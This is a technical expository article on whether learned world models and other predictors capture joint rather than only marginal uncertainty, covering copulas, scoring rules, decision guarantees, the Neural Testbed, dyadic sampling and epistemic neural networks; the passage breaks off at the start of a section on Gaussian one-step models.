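# Evaluating whether learned world models capture joint uncertainty over consequences

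## What does it mean to predict outcomes jointly?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action. An agent (any system that chooses actions) can use one to try out a plan before acting on it. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber brought it into deep learning by training agents inside simulations generated by a neural network. World models are now used in robotics, autonomous driving and video generation. Formally, a world model is a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′, given the present state s and the action a.

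A delivery robot is waiting to cross a two-lane road, with a car approaching in each lane. Given the cars' positions and speeds and the action "cross now", its world model predicts the scene half a second later. Feeding that prediction back into the model gives the scene after a full second, and so on until the simulated robot reaches the far side. Each trajectory simulated this way is called a rollout. Because the model's predictions are probabilistic, both cars might stop in one rollout of a plan while one drives through in another. To plan, the robot might run a thousand rollouts of "cross now" and a thousand of "wait", score each one for speed and safety, and choose the plan with the better average score.

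Suppose a model correctly gives each of two cars a 10% chance of failing to stop. Those two probabilities don't determine how often both cars fail to stop. All four rows below are consistent with them.

| How the failures relate | Both cars stop | Exactly one stops | Neither stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| They are independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| They coincide half the time | 85% | 10% | 5% |
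| They always coincide | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Which row is worst depends on the robot. If it can dodge one car but not two, the last row is ten times as dangerous as independence. If any car that fails to stop will hit it, the last row is the safest of the four, because the failures occur together in the same few crossings.

The 10% for each car is a marginal distribution, meaning the predicted probabilities for one quantity at one time, taken alone. A full row of the table is a joint distribution, which covers several quantities together, including how they vary with each other. With the marginals fixed, the rows differ only in their dependence structure.

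Sklar's theorem, a result from 1959, makes this division exact. Any joint distribution F of quantities x₁, …, xₙ with marginals F₁, …, Fₙ has the form

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)),

where each F gives the probability of landing at or below the stated values, and the function C is the copula. Lin (2026), in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*, explains it through percentiles. Replace each car's speed by its percentile within that car's own predicted distribution, so that every marginal becomes uniform. Whatever pattern remains, such as both cars tending to be unusually fast on the same occasions, is the copula. The theorem also runs in the other direction: any set of marginals combines with any copula into a legitimate joint distribution. A world model can therefore have perfect marginals and any copula at all, however wrong.

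Marginals and dependence separate cleanly only for continuous quantities. Geenens (2023) stresses in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)* that for discrete quantities the copula is no longer unique, and the part of it that the data determine still depends on the marginals. For yes/no outcomes like the two cars, the odds ratio is a better measure of dependence. In the third row of the table it is (85 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 17, while independence always gives 1. Lin shows that if all four cells are positive, the two marginals and the odds ratio determine the whole table. The dependence part grows quickly with more variables, because N yes/no variables have only N marginal probabilities but their joint table has 2ᴺ − 1 free numbers. For ten cars, the marginals account for 10 of 1,023.

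### Two agents and a coin

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin to isolate the problem. One agent believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Another believes that the coin either always lands heads, with probability 2/3, or always lands tails, with probability 1/3. For any single toss, both agents predict heads with probability 2/3 and tails with probability 1/3.

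The two agents give different probabilities for n tails in a row. The first treats the tosses as independent and gives (1/3)ⁿ. The second gives 1/3 for any n, because it is unsure only whether the coin always lands tails or always lands heads. For five tosses, these probabilities are 1/243 and 1/3. After seeing one tail, the first agent still gives 1/3 to tails on the next toss, while the second is certain of tails. Checking single tosses of fresh coins cannot show which agent is right, because both give tails a probability of 1/3.

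Predicting outcomes jointly can change what an agent should do. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that wants as many heads as possible and must choose between a fair coin and a coin that always lands the same way, heads or tails with equal probability. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. The right policy is to toss the unknown coin first, keep it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. Over ten tosses, this gives 7.25 heads on average, against 5 for the fair coin alone. An agent with only marginal predictions has no reason to prefer either coin. Some other decisions depend only on marginals, so the difference between the two coins doesn't affect them.

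### Where dependence arises for a planner

For an agent that plans with a world model, dependence can arise in four places.

- Between state variables at one moment. A car 20 meters away is a threat if it is also fast. A model that has the right spread of distances and the right spread of speeds, but pairs them at random, will put fast cars in the wrong places.
- Between time steps. Suppose the distance a braking car covers in each of 20 short steps is uncertain by 10 centimeters. If the deviations are independent they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by about 45 centimeters. If one set of worn brakes causes them all, they add up to 2 meters.
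- Between other agents. Drivers react to each other and to the same things. Two drivers who see the robot step out may both brake; two drivers negotiating a narrow gap will usually go one at a time, which is dependence of the opposite sign.
- Between the consequences of different actions that share an unknown cause. If the road is icy, crossing now is risky, and so is crossing in a minute or at the next corner.

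The last of these is the least obvious, since the robot carries out only one plan and nobody observes what the others would have led to. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the next state as a draw from p(s′ | s, a, e), where e is the environment, such as a particular street on a particular day. The agent may not know which environment it is in, but e stays fixed throughout an episode, so every step of every plan shares it. A planner that ignores this will count the next corner as a fallback if this crossing is slippery, although ice on one probably means ice on the other. It will also fail to use one cautious step onto the road as evidence about all the other routes.

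### Randomness and ignorance

The shared e reflects a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model of the world is right, and more data would reduce it. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) gave structural engineers a pragmatic test, which classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model. More relevant here, they warned that epistemic uncertainty can introduce dependence among random events, which an analyst who mislabels the uncertainty may overlook.

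The mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand. Say the robot gives a 10% chance to ice on the road. On a dry road each car fails to stop 1% of the time, on ice 20% of the time, and once the road condition is known the two cars fail independently. Each car's marginal failure probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. For both cars together, the robot has to average over the road conditions after multiplying:

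P(both fail) = 0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (20%)² ≈ 0.41%.

Multiplying the marginals instead gives 2.9% × 2.9% ≈ 0.08%, which is too low by a factor of almost five. The predictions are coupled because one car skidding is evidence of ice, although the noise in each car's braking is independent of the other's. After seeing the first car skid, the robot should raise its estimate for the second from 2.9% to about 14%. If a thermometer rules out ice, the first skid should no longer change the estimate for the second.

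When outcomes are independent given the environment e, their covariance (a measure of how much they vary together) equals the covariance of their expected values across the environments the agent considers possible. If the agent is certain of e, the covariance is zero. Engineers use the same structure in reliability models. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-layer model, with the unknown parameters in the outer layer and the random loads and strengths in the inner one.

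*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses joint predictions to find out what a network does not know. In its example, a network gives 50% to each label for a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. This could mean that people disagree about the drawing, or that everyone would give the same label but the network has not had enough training data to learn which. Predicting the labels that two random people would give distinguishes these cases: each of the four combinations gets 25% in the first, while rabbit–rabbit and duck–duck get 50% each in the second. A conventional network outputs only the marginal for each input, and multiplying those marginals gives 25% for every combination in both cases.

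Dependence can be treated as a sign of ignorance when two people label a drawing, because neither influences the other. Drivers respond to each other, so a robot that knew everything about the road would still need a joint distribution over what two cars will do in a narrow gap.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less firm than their definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another that tracks the coin's physical state. Similarly, ice is random to a designer considering a whole winter, but a robot at one crossing can find out whether it is there. The coupling between the cars is the same whether the uncertainty about ice is called aleatoric or epistemic.

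More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions, where a hidden bit decides the outcomes in one region and all the training data come from the other. More data from the familiar region does not reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation from the unfamiliar region removes it entirely. Similarly, if a robot has trained only in summer, more summer data would do little to reduce its uncertainty about ice.

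Measuring epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately is even harder. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on a standard set of small images and found that the epistemic estimate rose steadily with the aleatoric one. If the two were cleanly separated, they could vary independently. (They also call for modeling a "joint distribution", but mean that of inputs and their labels, not of several outcomes.) For planning, this is a reason to test joint predictions directly rather than rely on separate estimates of the two uncertainties.

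### Calibration and scoring

The oldest test of a probabilistic forecast is calibration. For example, events that a model gives a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is necessary but weak. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated and of little use. Calibration on single outcomes also doesn't measure the dependence between them. Suppose two thirds of the coins in a bag always land heads, the rest always land tails, and each coin is tossed once. Both of Wen and colleagues' agents are then perfectly calibrated.

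A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happened. It is proper if forecasting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a higher one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states the same definition for rewards, where higher is better, and notes that proper rules encourage forecasters to be honest. One plausible rule that is not proper sets the penalty to one minus the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, a forecaster who reports probability q for heads has an expected penalty of 2/3 − q/3. This is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster does better by claiming certainty than by reporting the true probability.

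The log score fixes this by taking the negative logarithm of the probability, or of the density for continuous quantities, that the forecast gave to what happened. It is also called the negative log-likelihood, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists it among the strictly proper rules. It applies unchanged to joint predictions, and Wen and colleagues use it to score the probability of a whole sequence of outcomes. In the example of the bag of coins that always land the same way, both agents have an average penalty of 0.64 on single tosses, using natural logarithms. On sequences of ten tosses, the agent that assumes independence averages 6.4, while the other stays at 0.64. With ordinary coins of bias 2/3, the agent that assumes independence does better, because the other gives probability zero to any sequence containing both heads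 and tails and gets an infinite penalty when one occurs.

Under the joint log score, the penalty for a sequence equals the penalty for the first outcome, plus the penalty for the second given the first, and so on. One-step scores can therefore expose a wrong dependence between time steps, provided the model receives each outcome before it predicts the next. If the model instead predicts every toss from the same starting information, and the evaluator adds up the separate penalties, the two agents again get the same total score.

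So a score is strictly proper only for the distribution the evaluator applies it to. If the evaluator applies the log score to each quantity separately, it is strictly proper for each marginal, but every joint distribution with the right marginals attains the minimum expected total. Scoring the joint distribution with the log score requires a probability or density for the complete outcome, and many world models supply only sampled rollouts. Evaluators score those models from samples, using the CRPS for one quantity at a time and the energy and variogram scores for several together.

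## When does an agent need joint predictions rather than separate ones?

An agent that has fixed its actions in advance, and whose rewards add up over time, needs only marginals. Write rₜ(sₜ) for the reward at step t, which depends on the state sₜ at that step. Expectations add up whether or not the quantities are independent, so over T steps

E[r₁(s₁) + … + r_T(s_T)] = E[r₁(s₁)] + … + E[r_T(s_T)].

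Each term on the right depends only on the predicted distribution of the state at one step. Suppose the delivery robot loses a cent for every second it blocks someone's way. If two world models predict the same chance of blocking at each second of a fixed plan, they also predict the same expected cost for that plan, even if one predicts a single long blockage and the other predicts many short ones.

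The result is narrower than it looks because "marginal" here means the distribution of everything the reward depends on at that step. A penalty for a car that is both near and fast therefore still requires the joint distribution of distance and speed. Also, many states are running totals, such as the distance a braking car has covered, and a model that gets the dependence between steps wrong will get the marginals of these totals wrong.

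The marginals also have to be right for the agent's particular situation, not only on average. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (Ye et al., 2026) gives an example in which a seller chooses between two ways of shipping an order. In half of all cases, the cheaper option arrives late and the more expensive one arrives on time. In the other half, the reverse happens, and the seller can see in advance which case applies. A forecast that gives each option a 50% chance of being late is correct on average, but a seller who relies on it always picks the cheaper option. If the more expensive option costs $1 more and lateness costs $11, this wastes $10 on half of the orders, or $5 per order on average. The loss grows without limit as the penalty for lateness rises.

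### Goals that depend on combinations

Expected reward stops being a sum of one-step terms when the goal depends on how outcomes combine. Suppose the robot's route has 16 legs, and the time for each leg has a standard deviation of 15 seconds. If every pair of legs has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the total over T legs is

Var = Tσ² + T(T − 1)ρσ² = Tσ²[1 + (T − 1)ρ],

where σ is the standard deviation of one leg. The sum contains T variances but T(T − 1) covariances, which for this route means 16 against 240. A correlation that is barely visible between any two legs can therefore dominate the total. With normally distributed times, the figures are as follows.

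| Correlation between legs | Standard deviation of the trip | Chance of being over 2 minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2 minutes | 16% |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 31% |

The expected arrival time is the same in every row, so the differences between rows don't matter if the robot's operator pays for each minute on the road. They do matter if the customer pays only for deliveries less than two minutes late, or if the operator penalizes unpredictable trips in proportion to the variance. More dependence can help if the deadline falls two minutes before the expected arrival, because the last column then gives the chance of meeting it.

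Goals of the form "every step must succeed" are even more sensitive to whether failures coincide. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time and are independent, all ten succeed in 35% of attempts. If the failures always coincide, all ten succeed in 90% of attempts, and if exactly one step fails in each attempt, all ten never succeed together. For goals of the form "at least one must succeed", coinciding failures instead lower the chance of success, because a backup that fails together with the original is no help.

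Wen and colleagues illustrate an "at least one" goal with a service that recommends two films out of four. The customer is one of two types, with equal probability, and the service has no way to tell which. The chances that the customer enjoys each film are:

| Customer | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
| Type B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
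| Unknown type | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

Judged one at a time, films 3 and 4 are the best. A type A customer dislikes both with probability 27% × 50% ≈ 13%, and the figure for type B is the same, so this pair succeeds 87% of the time. Films 1 and 2 succeed almost every time, because whichever type the customer is, one of the two is a sure hit. (The 100% and 0% in the table are rounded.) Multiplying the marginals hides this:

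| Pair | Chance of enjoying at least one, from multiplied marginals | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 1 and 3 | 81% | 75% |
| 1 and 4 | 81% | 87% |
| 3 and 4 | 85% | 87% |

The pair that looks worst is the best. Once the type is known, the customer's reactions to different films are independent, so all the dependence comes from not knowing the type, just as the dependence between the two cars came from not knowing about the ice. If the aim were instead to maximize the expected number of films enjoyed, the marginals would be enough, and films 3 and 4 would be the right choice, with an expected 1.23 films enjoyed compared with 1.

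### How much reward a joint error can cost

Wen and colleagues also prove a general guarantee. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected log score of a forecast minus the expected log score of the ideal one. Here the ideal forecast P is what perfect inference from the agent's training data would give, and P̂ is the agent's own joint forecast. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent picks the action â with the highest expected reward under P̂, then Wen and colleagues' Proposition 2.1 states that

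expected reward of â ≥ best achievable expected reward − √(2 d_KL),

where d_KL is the expected KL divergence between the two joint distributions.

The proof is short. Let a* be the action that is best under P. The agent's forecast ranks â at least as high as a*, so any loss must come from misjudging the difference between their rewards. For each complete outcome y that difference lies between −1 and 1, so the forecast can misjudge its expected value by at most Σ|P(y) − P̂(y)|, summed over all complete outcomes. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds this sum by the square root of twice the KL divergence. A further standard step, Jensen's inequality, carries the bound over to averages. (The printed proof ends with the reward that P̂ predicts for â and treats it as the reward that â really earns. Working with the difference between the two actions closes this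 gap and gives the same constant.)

A joint error of 0.005 nats (the unit of log scores that use natural logarithms) therefore limits the loss to 0.1, a tenth of the full range of reward. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, which is the full range, so it is uninformative.

Even perfect marginals cannot guarantee good decisions. Osband and colleagues prove this in their paper on epistemic neural networks, with a case that amounts to calling τ coins that will all land the same way, heads or tails with equal probability. The reward is 1 − ((right calls − wrong calls)/τ)², which is highest when exactly half of the calls are right. With an even number of coins, calling heads on half of them and tails on the rest always gives the full reward of 1. An agent that multiplies marginals expects 1 − 1/τ from every set of calls, so the marginals give it no help in choosing an action. It has to choose at random,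 which does give 1 − 1/τ on average. The loss shrinks as the number of coins grows, from half of the reward with two coins to 1% with a hundred.

### Plans that react to what happens

The additive result also fails when the agent can change its plan along the way, even if the total reward is still a sum of the rewards at each step. A later reward then depends on an action the agent chose after seeing an earlier outcome, so its expected value depends on the joint distribution of the two outcomes. The choice between the fair coin and the coin that always lands the same way is an example.

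Wen and colleagues extend that choice to K actions. All but the last are like the fair coin, and the last is like the coin that always lands the same way. An agent with only marginal predictions cannot tell the last action from the others, so the average number of steps it needs to find the best action is proportional to K.

Joint information matters even to an agent that only predicts the next outcome, if it has to learn as it goes. Suppose a forecaster believes at first that every bias of a coin is equally likely. It should give heads a probability of 50% after seeing one head and one tail, and also after seeing a hundred of each. If the next toss is heads, the probability should rise to 60% in the first case but only to 50.2% in the second. A forecaster that remembers only the 50% cannot make the right update, because it has lost the information about how much one toss should change its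 prediction for the next.

Wen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 makes this precise for agents that update their memory θₜ from its current content and the newest observation, without going back to the old data Dₜ. If such an agent's one-step predictions from time t to the end have a total KL error of at most ε, then

I(future outcomes; θₜ) ≥ I(future outcomes; Dₜ) − ε,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, taken here with the inputs known. In other words, the memory must keep everything that the data revealed about the joint distribution of the future, except for ε nats. Li (2022), in *From Prediction to Decisions*, sets out the proof as a recursion. The KL divergence for the whole future splits into the error on the next outcome plus the error on the rest. Since the agent computes its next memory from its present memory and the new observation, that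 next memory cannot contain more information than those two do. Repeating the argument at every step bounds the joint error by the sum of the one-step errors.

The theorem covers agents whose predictions don't influence what they see next. For agents whose predictions do, Wen and colleagues analyze Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for balancing exploration against reward. At each step the agent draws one possible world from its current beliefs, takes the action that would be best in that world, and updates on the result. The agent tries actions with uncertain payoffs because they are best in some of the worlds it draws. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

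Their version needs only an agent that can generate imagined outcomes. At each step the agent generates τ rounds of results for all K actions. The algorithm then works out what someone who had seen those results would believe about the success rates, draws one set of rates from those beliefs, and picks the action with the highest rate. If the KL error of the τ imagined rounds is at most ε at every step, the regret after T steps satisfies

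Regret(T) ≤ √(½ K T log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T.

The square root at the front is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, which allows a regret per step that shrinks toward zero over time. The term K/√(2τ) accounts for simulating only finitely many rounds, and √(2ε) accounts for errors in the predictions. The bound allows both of these losses at every step, however long the agent runs.

To keep K/√(2τ) at or below a fixed loss δ per step, τ must be at least K²/(2δ²), so the number of rounds the agent must predict well grows with the square of K. Wen and colleagues describe this number as proportional to K, which is true only if the constant may also depend on K. With ten actions and a loss of 0.1, the agent must predict 5,000 imagined rounds, or 50,000 separate results. The joint KL error over all of them must stay below 0.005 nats to keep the other term at 0.1 as well. The theorem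 shows that good joint predictions are enough for efficient exploration, but few learned models could meet its conditions at values like these.

Later theory has moved toward conditions that are easier to check. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) replaces sampling from explicit beliefs with a sequence model that generates the outcomes the agent has not seen one at a time, each conditional on those before it. With a perfect sequence model, the regret bound is the same as for exact Thompson sampling. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the approach to imperfect models and to decisions that depend on context. Its bound depends on the model only through the model's prediction loss on offline data, so there is no need to check the agent's error after every possible history. The approach still requires good joint predictions,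 because a sequence model's losses summed over a sequence are its joint log score.

### The Neural Testbed

These theorems show that bad joint predictions can ruin decisions, but not that common learning methods make bad joint predictions. To test whether they do, Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed, released in 2021. It generates artificial classification problems from random neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units each. Each network maps a point in the plane to the probabilities of two labels. An agent trains on 1 to 1,000 labeled points and then predicts labels for new points, at three levels of noise. Because the evaluator knows the generating network, they can compute how far the agent's predictions are from the true probabilities and produce as much test data as they need.

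The testbed scores each agent's predictions by KL divergence, both on one input at a time and on ten inputs jointly. Lower is better, and zero would require full knowledge of the generating network. The agents differ mainly in how they represent uncertainty about their weights.

| Agent | Source of uncertainty | One input | Ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | several networks with different starting weights | 0.128 | 1.356 |
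| Dropout | random units switched off | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | a learned distribution for each weight | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | a second network that generates weights from random input | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | an ensemble with a fixed random network added to each member | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin MCMC | weights sampled by a long random walk | 0.122 | 0.947 |

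On single inputs, the agents performed almost equally well, and each classified about 79% of the points correctly. On joint predictions for ten inputs, ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop did no better than the plain network, which multiplies its marginals. These were then among the most popular methods for estimating uncertainty in deep learning. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the result, because Osband and colleagues chose every agent's settings using a weighted sum of the single-input and ten-input scores.

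Comparing the two ensembles is most informative because they differ only in whether they include the fixed random networks. Training never changes these networks, so they keep the members' predictions apart where there is little data. Including them hardly affects the average prediction at one input, but it cuts the joint error by a quarter. The advantage appears mostly with small training sets and grows with the number of inputs scored together. The Langevin method did best overall but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

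Osband and colleagues then had the same agents make decisions. In each test, an agent used Thompson sampling to choose among 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers, over 50,000 steps. A random network again determined the rewards. Across agents and random seeds, the correlation between total regret and the ten-input error was 0.69 (uncertainty range 0.62 to 0.75). The correlation with the single-input error was −0.12, and its range of −0.34 to 0.09 includes zero.

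The contrast is real, but the setup somewhat favors joint scores. After tuning, the agents' single-input scores barely differed, so those scores could not correlate strongly with anything. The comparison also covered only six kinds of agent, because the Langevin method was too slow to include. Thompson sampling explores by drawing different possible worlds, so a plain network, which represents only one, was bound to do badly. The experiment shows that among methods with similar marginals, joint scores can identify the ones that explore well, but not that marginal quality is unimportant for decisions.

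When Osband and colleagues changed the generating networks' width and activation function, the ranking by joint score remained stable, but the ranking by single-input score sometimes reversed.

### Why random inputs test little

Wang, Sun and Grosse questioned in 2021 whether joint log scores were worth computing, arguing that marginal scores almost entirely determine them in practice. They proposed measuring predicted correlations instead. Wen and colleagues replied that a small joint KL error, unlike a small marginal one, guarantees good decisions. Both positions can be right, because how much a joint score adds depends on which inputs the evaluator scores together.

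Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, use a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias, to explain when joint predictions matter. Suppose the bag holds 1,000 coins and each test consists of ten tosses of randomly chosen coins. The chance that any coin is tossed more than once is only about 4%. Without a repeat, no toss carries information about another, so an agent that treats all tosses as independent scores as well as an ideal one. That agent would still be useless for finding a good coin, because it never learns from the tosses it has seen. In general, a joint score can differ from the sum of the marginal scores only if some test outcomes carry information about others.

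High-dimensional inputs cause the same problem, since two random points are rarely close enough for one point's label to help much in predicting the other's. Using logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, Osband and colleagues compared an ideal agent with one that always predicts 50%. With five or more input dimensions, even scoring 10,000 random inputs jointly did not separate the two agents' errors by a factor of two.

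Testing the same coin ten times would fix this but create another problem. An agent that treats the whole bag as a single coin could then get a perfect score without being able to tell a good coin from a bad one. Osband and colleagues address this with dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and fills each batch of ten by choosing between them at random. To score well, an agent has to link repeats of the same input without linking the two inputs to each other when they are unrelated. With batches of only ten, this method distinguished the ideal agent from the uninformed one in every dimension tested.

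With 100-dimensional inputs, testing joint predictions at ten random points revealed no significant differences between agents beyond those in their marginal predictions, but dyadic sampling revealed them again. The agents' dyadic scores on ten real datasets, including handwritten digits and small photographs, had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on the testbed's artificial problems.

Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and note that an agent can do well on it but badly on larger joint predictions. They show that testing two inputs at a time is enough for Gaussian processes, where all dependence comes from pairs. An agent could also exploit the exact repeats in a batch. In the epistemic neural network paper, they guard against this by cropping and flipping each copy of an image differently, which did not change the ranking of the agents they compared.

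A more serious limitation for a planner is that dyadic sampling mostly tests whether an agent links an input to itself, because two random inputs in a high-dimensional space are usually almost unrelated. A robot also needs to know that ice at one crossing makes ice at the next corner more likely. Testing that requires pairs of different situations that share an unknown cause, which random sampling rarely produces.

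### Epistemic neural networks and what came after

Large ensembles are expensive, since each member is a complete network. Epistemic neural networks are a more general way to produce joint predictions. Such a network takes an additional random input z, called the epistemic index, and each value of z gives one possible version of the predictions. For inputs x₁, …, x_τ, the joint prediction is

P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z).

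This is the calculation used earlier for the two cars and the ice. An ensemble is the special case in which z selects a member. If the predictions don't change with z, the formula reduces to the product of the marginals.

Osband and colleagues designed one such network, the epinet, as a small addition to an existing network. It takes the existing network's internal features and z as input and adds a correction to the output. Part of the epinet is a fixed random network, which plays the same role as the prior functions in the testbed. The training loss is an ordinary marginal one, and the dependence between predictions comes from the fixed network. Training corrects the predictions near the data for every z but leaves the random variation elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure approaches exact Bayesian inference as the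 dimension of z grows.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, adding an epinet to a network left its marginal scores almost unchanged. The combined model's joint score, measured with dyadic sampling, was much better than that of an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, although the combined model had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports the same advantage in joint predictions when the test images differ systematically from the training images.

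Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. When developers train a model from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Every choice costs money, so it helps to ask about informative pairs. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the best of several methods used a form of Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network to select answers.

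Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this with a language model of nine billion parameters. They gave the reward model 100 additional output heads, each with its own fixed random network. The language model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the system asked for a choice between the two answers on which the heads disagreed most, measured by the variance of the predicted choice across heads. This variance equals the covariance between the choices of two independent people shown the same pair, so it cannot be computed from marginal predictions alone. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched standard training on 200,000. Extrapolating from fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match standard training on a billion.

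It is hard to tell how much of the tenfold saving comes from better uncertainty estimates. The standard method collects all its feedback before updating the language model, while the new one updates continuously. Continuous updating without any uncertainty estimates did much better than the standard method, and choosing pairs by disagreement improved results further. A larger language model simulated the human choices, and Asghari and colleagues did not score joint predictions directly. Five of the eight researchers had also worked on the Neural Testbed, so the study extends that work and is not an independent check of it.

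These experiments test classifiers and reward models, not world models. In them, one outcome doesn't influence another, and all the dependence between outcomes comes from ignorance. The results support the claim that joint predictions matter for exploration, but they provide little evidence about dependence between drivers who react to each other, or about errors that build up over a long rollout.

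### Does one task need the whole joint distribution?

Wen and colleagues' guarantee holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, but a single task may need much less accuracy in the joint predictions. The coin from the earlier example always lands the same way, heads with probability 2/3. If an agent treats its tosses as independent, its joint KL error over ten tosses is about 5.7 nats, far beyond the point where the guarantee becomes uninformative. Yet this error does no harm if the agent only has to decide whether to buy all ten tosses at a fixed price per head, because the expected number of heads depends only on the marginals.

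The guarantee is also hard to use. Limiting the loss to 1% of the reward range requires a joint error below 0.00005 nats. The joint error of a 100-step rollout is the sum of the errors at each step, given the steps before it, so the average error per step must be below 0.0000005 nats. And if a rare crash sets the reward range, 1% of that range may exceed the total reward the robot could get in normal operation.

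One alternative is to check only what the decision uses. For a fixed plan and a known reward function, each rollout produces one number, its total reward. If the model gets the distribution of that total right, the agent can correctly account for a deadline or a penalty for variance, even if the model makes errors that never affect the total. The evaluator can then score one quantity instead of hundreds.

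Decision calibration, as defined in *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), goes further by requiring predictions to be unbiased only within each group of occasions on which they lead to the same action. The shipping example shows that this can be too weak. The seller always picks the cheaper option, which is late 50% of the time, as forecast. The forecast is therefore decision-calibrated, even though the seller loses $5 per order. A stricter condition, decision cross-calibration, also groups the occasions by what a set of benchmark policies would have done. Suppose one benchmark policy picks whichever option will arrive on time. When it picks the more expensive option, the cheaper one is always late, so the 50% forecast is clearly wrong for that group. *Collaborative Prediction* states that cross-calibration is enough to make regret relative to the benchmark policies shrink over time.

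These narrower conditions suit a system with one job, such as a robot that always crosses the same kind of road for the same reward. They require someone to list the relevant plans or benchmark policies in advance, but a planner may compare thousands of unlisted plans and may react to what it sees while carrying one out. If its developers later change the reward, such as by adding a deadline, dependence that was harmless can start to matter, and the earlier test results no longer apply. The case for testing the joint distribution itself is therefore stronger when developers know less about how an agent will use the world model.

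## How do learned world models represent joint uncertainty, and where do they lose it?

A model that predicts one step at a time can represent any joint distribution over a trajectory. The chain rule of probability writes that distribution as a product of one-step predictions,

p(s₁, …, s_T | s₀, a) = p(s₁ | s₀, a) × p(s₂ | s₀, s₁, a) × … × p(s_T | s₀, …, s_{T−1}, a),

where a stands for the planned actions. The equation is exact as long as each factor covers the whole next state and can depend on all the earlier ones. Most world models simplify the factors, for instance by dropping every state except the latest, and each simplification rules out some kind of dependence.

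*Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (Baumann, Wiese and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule with very little simplification. Its model starts from a single image in which a user has marked some points, such as the balls on a billiard table, and predicts how the points will move. At each step it samples a movement for the first point, then one for the second given the first, and so on, with all the earlier steps as input. If one ball swerves, the next ball's movement can depend on that within the same step. The draws must happen in sequence, so 20 points over 50 steps take 1,000 draws. The model is still fast enough to simulate thousands of futures from one image, because it tracks only the marked points and doesn't generate images.

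### Gaussian steps and mixtures

Simpler one-step models are common in robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Its networks output a mean and a variance for every state variable, which define a Gaussian distribution with diagonal covariance. The next values of the variables are therefore independent given the current state and action.

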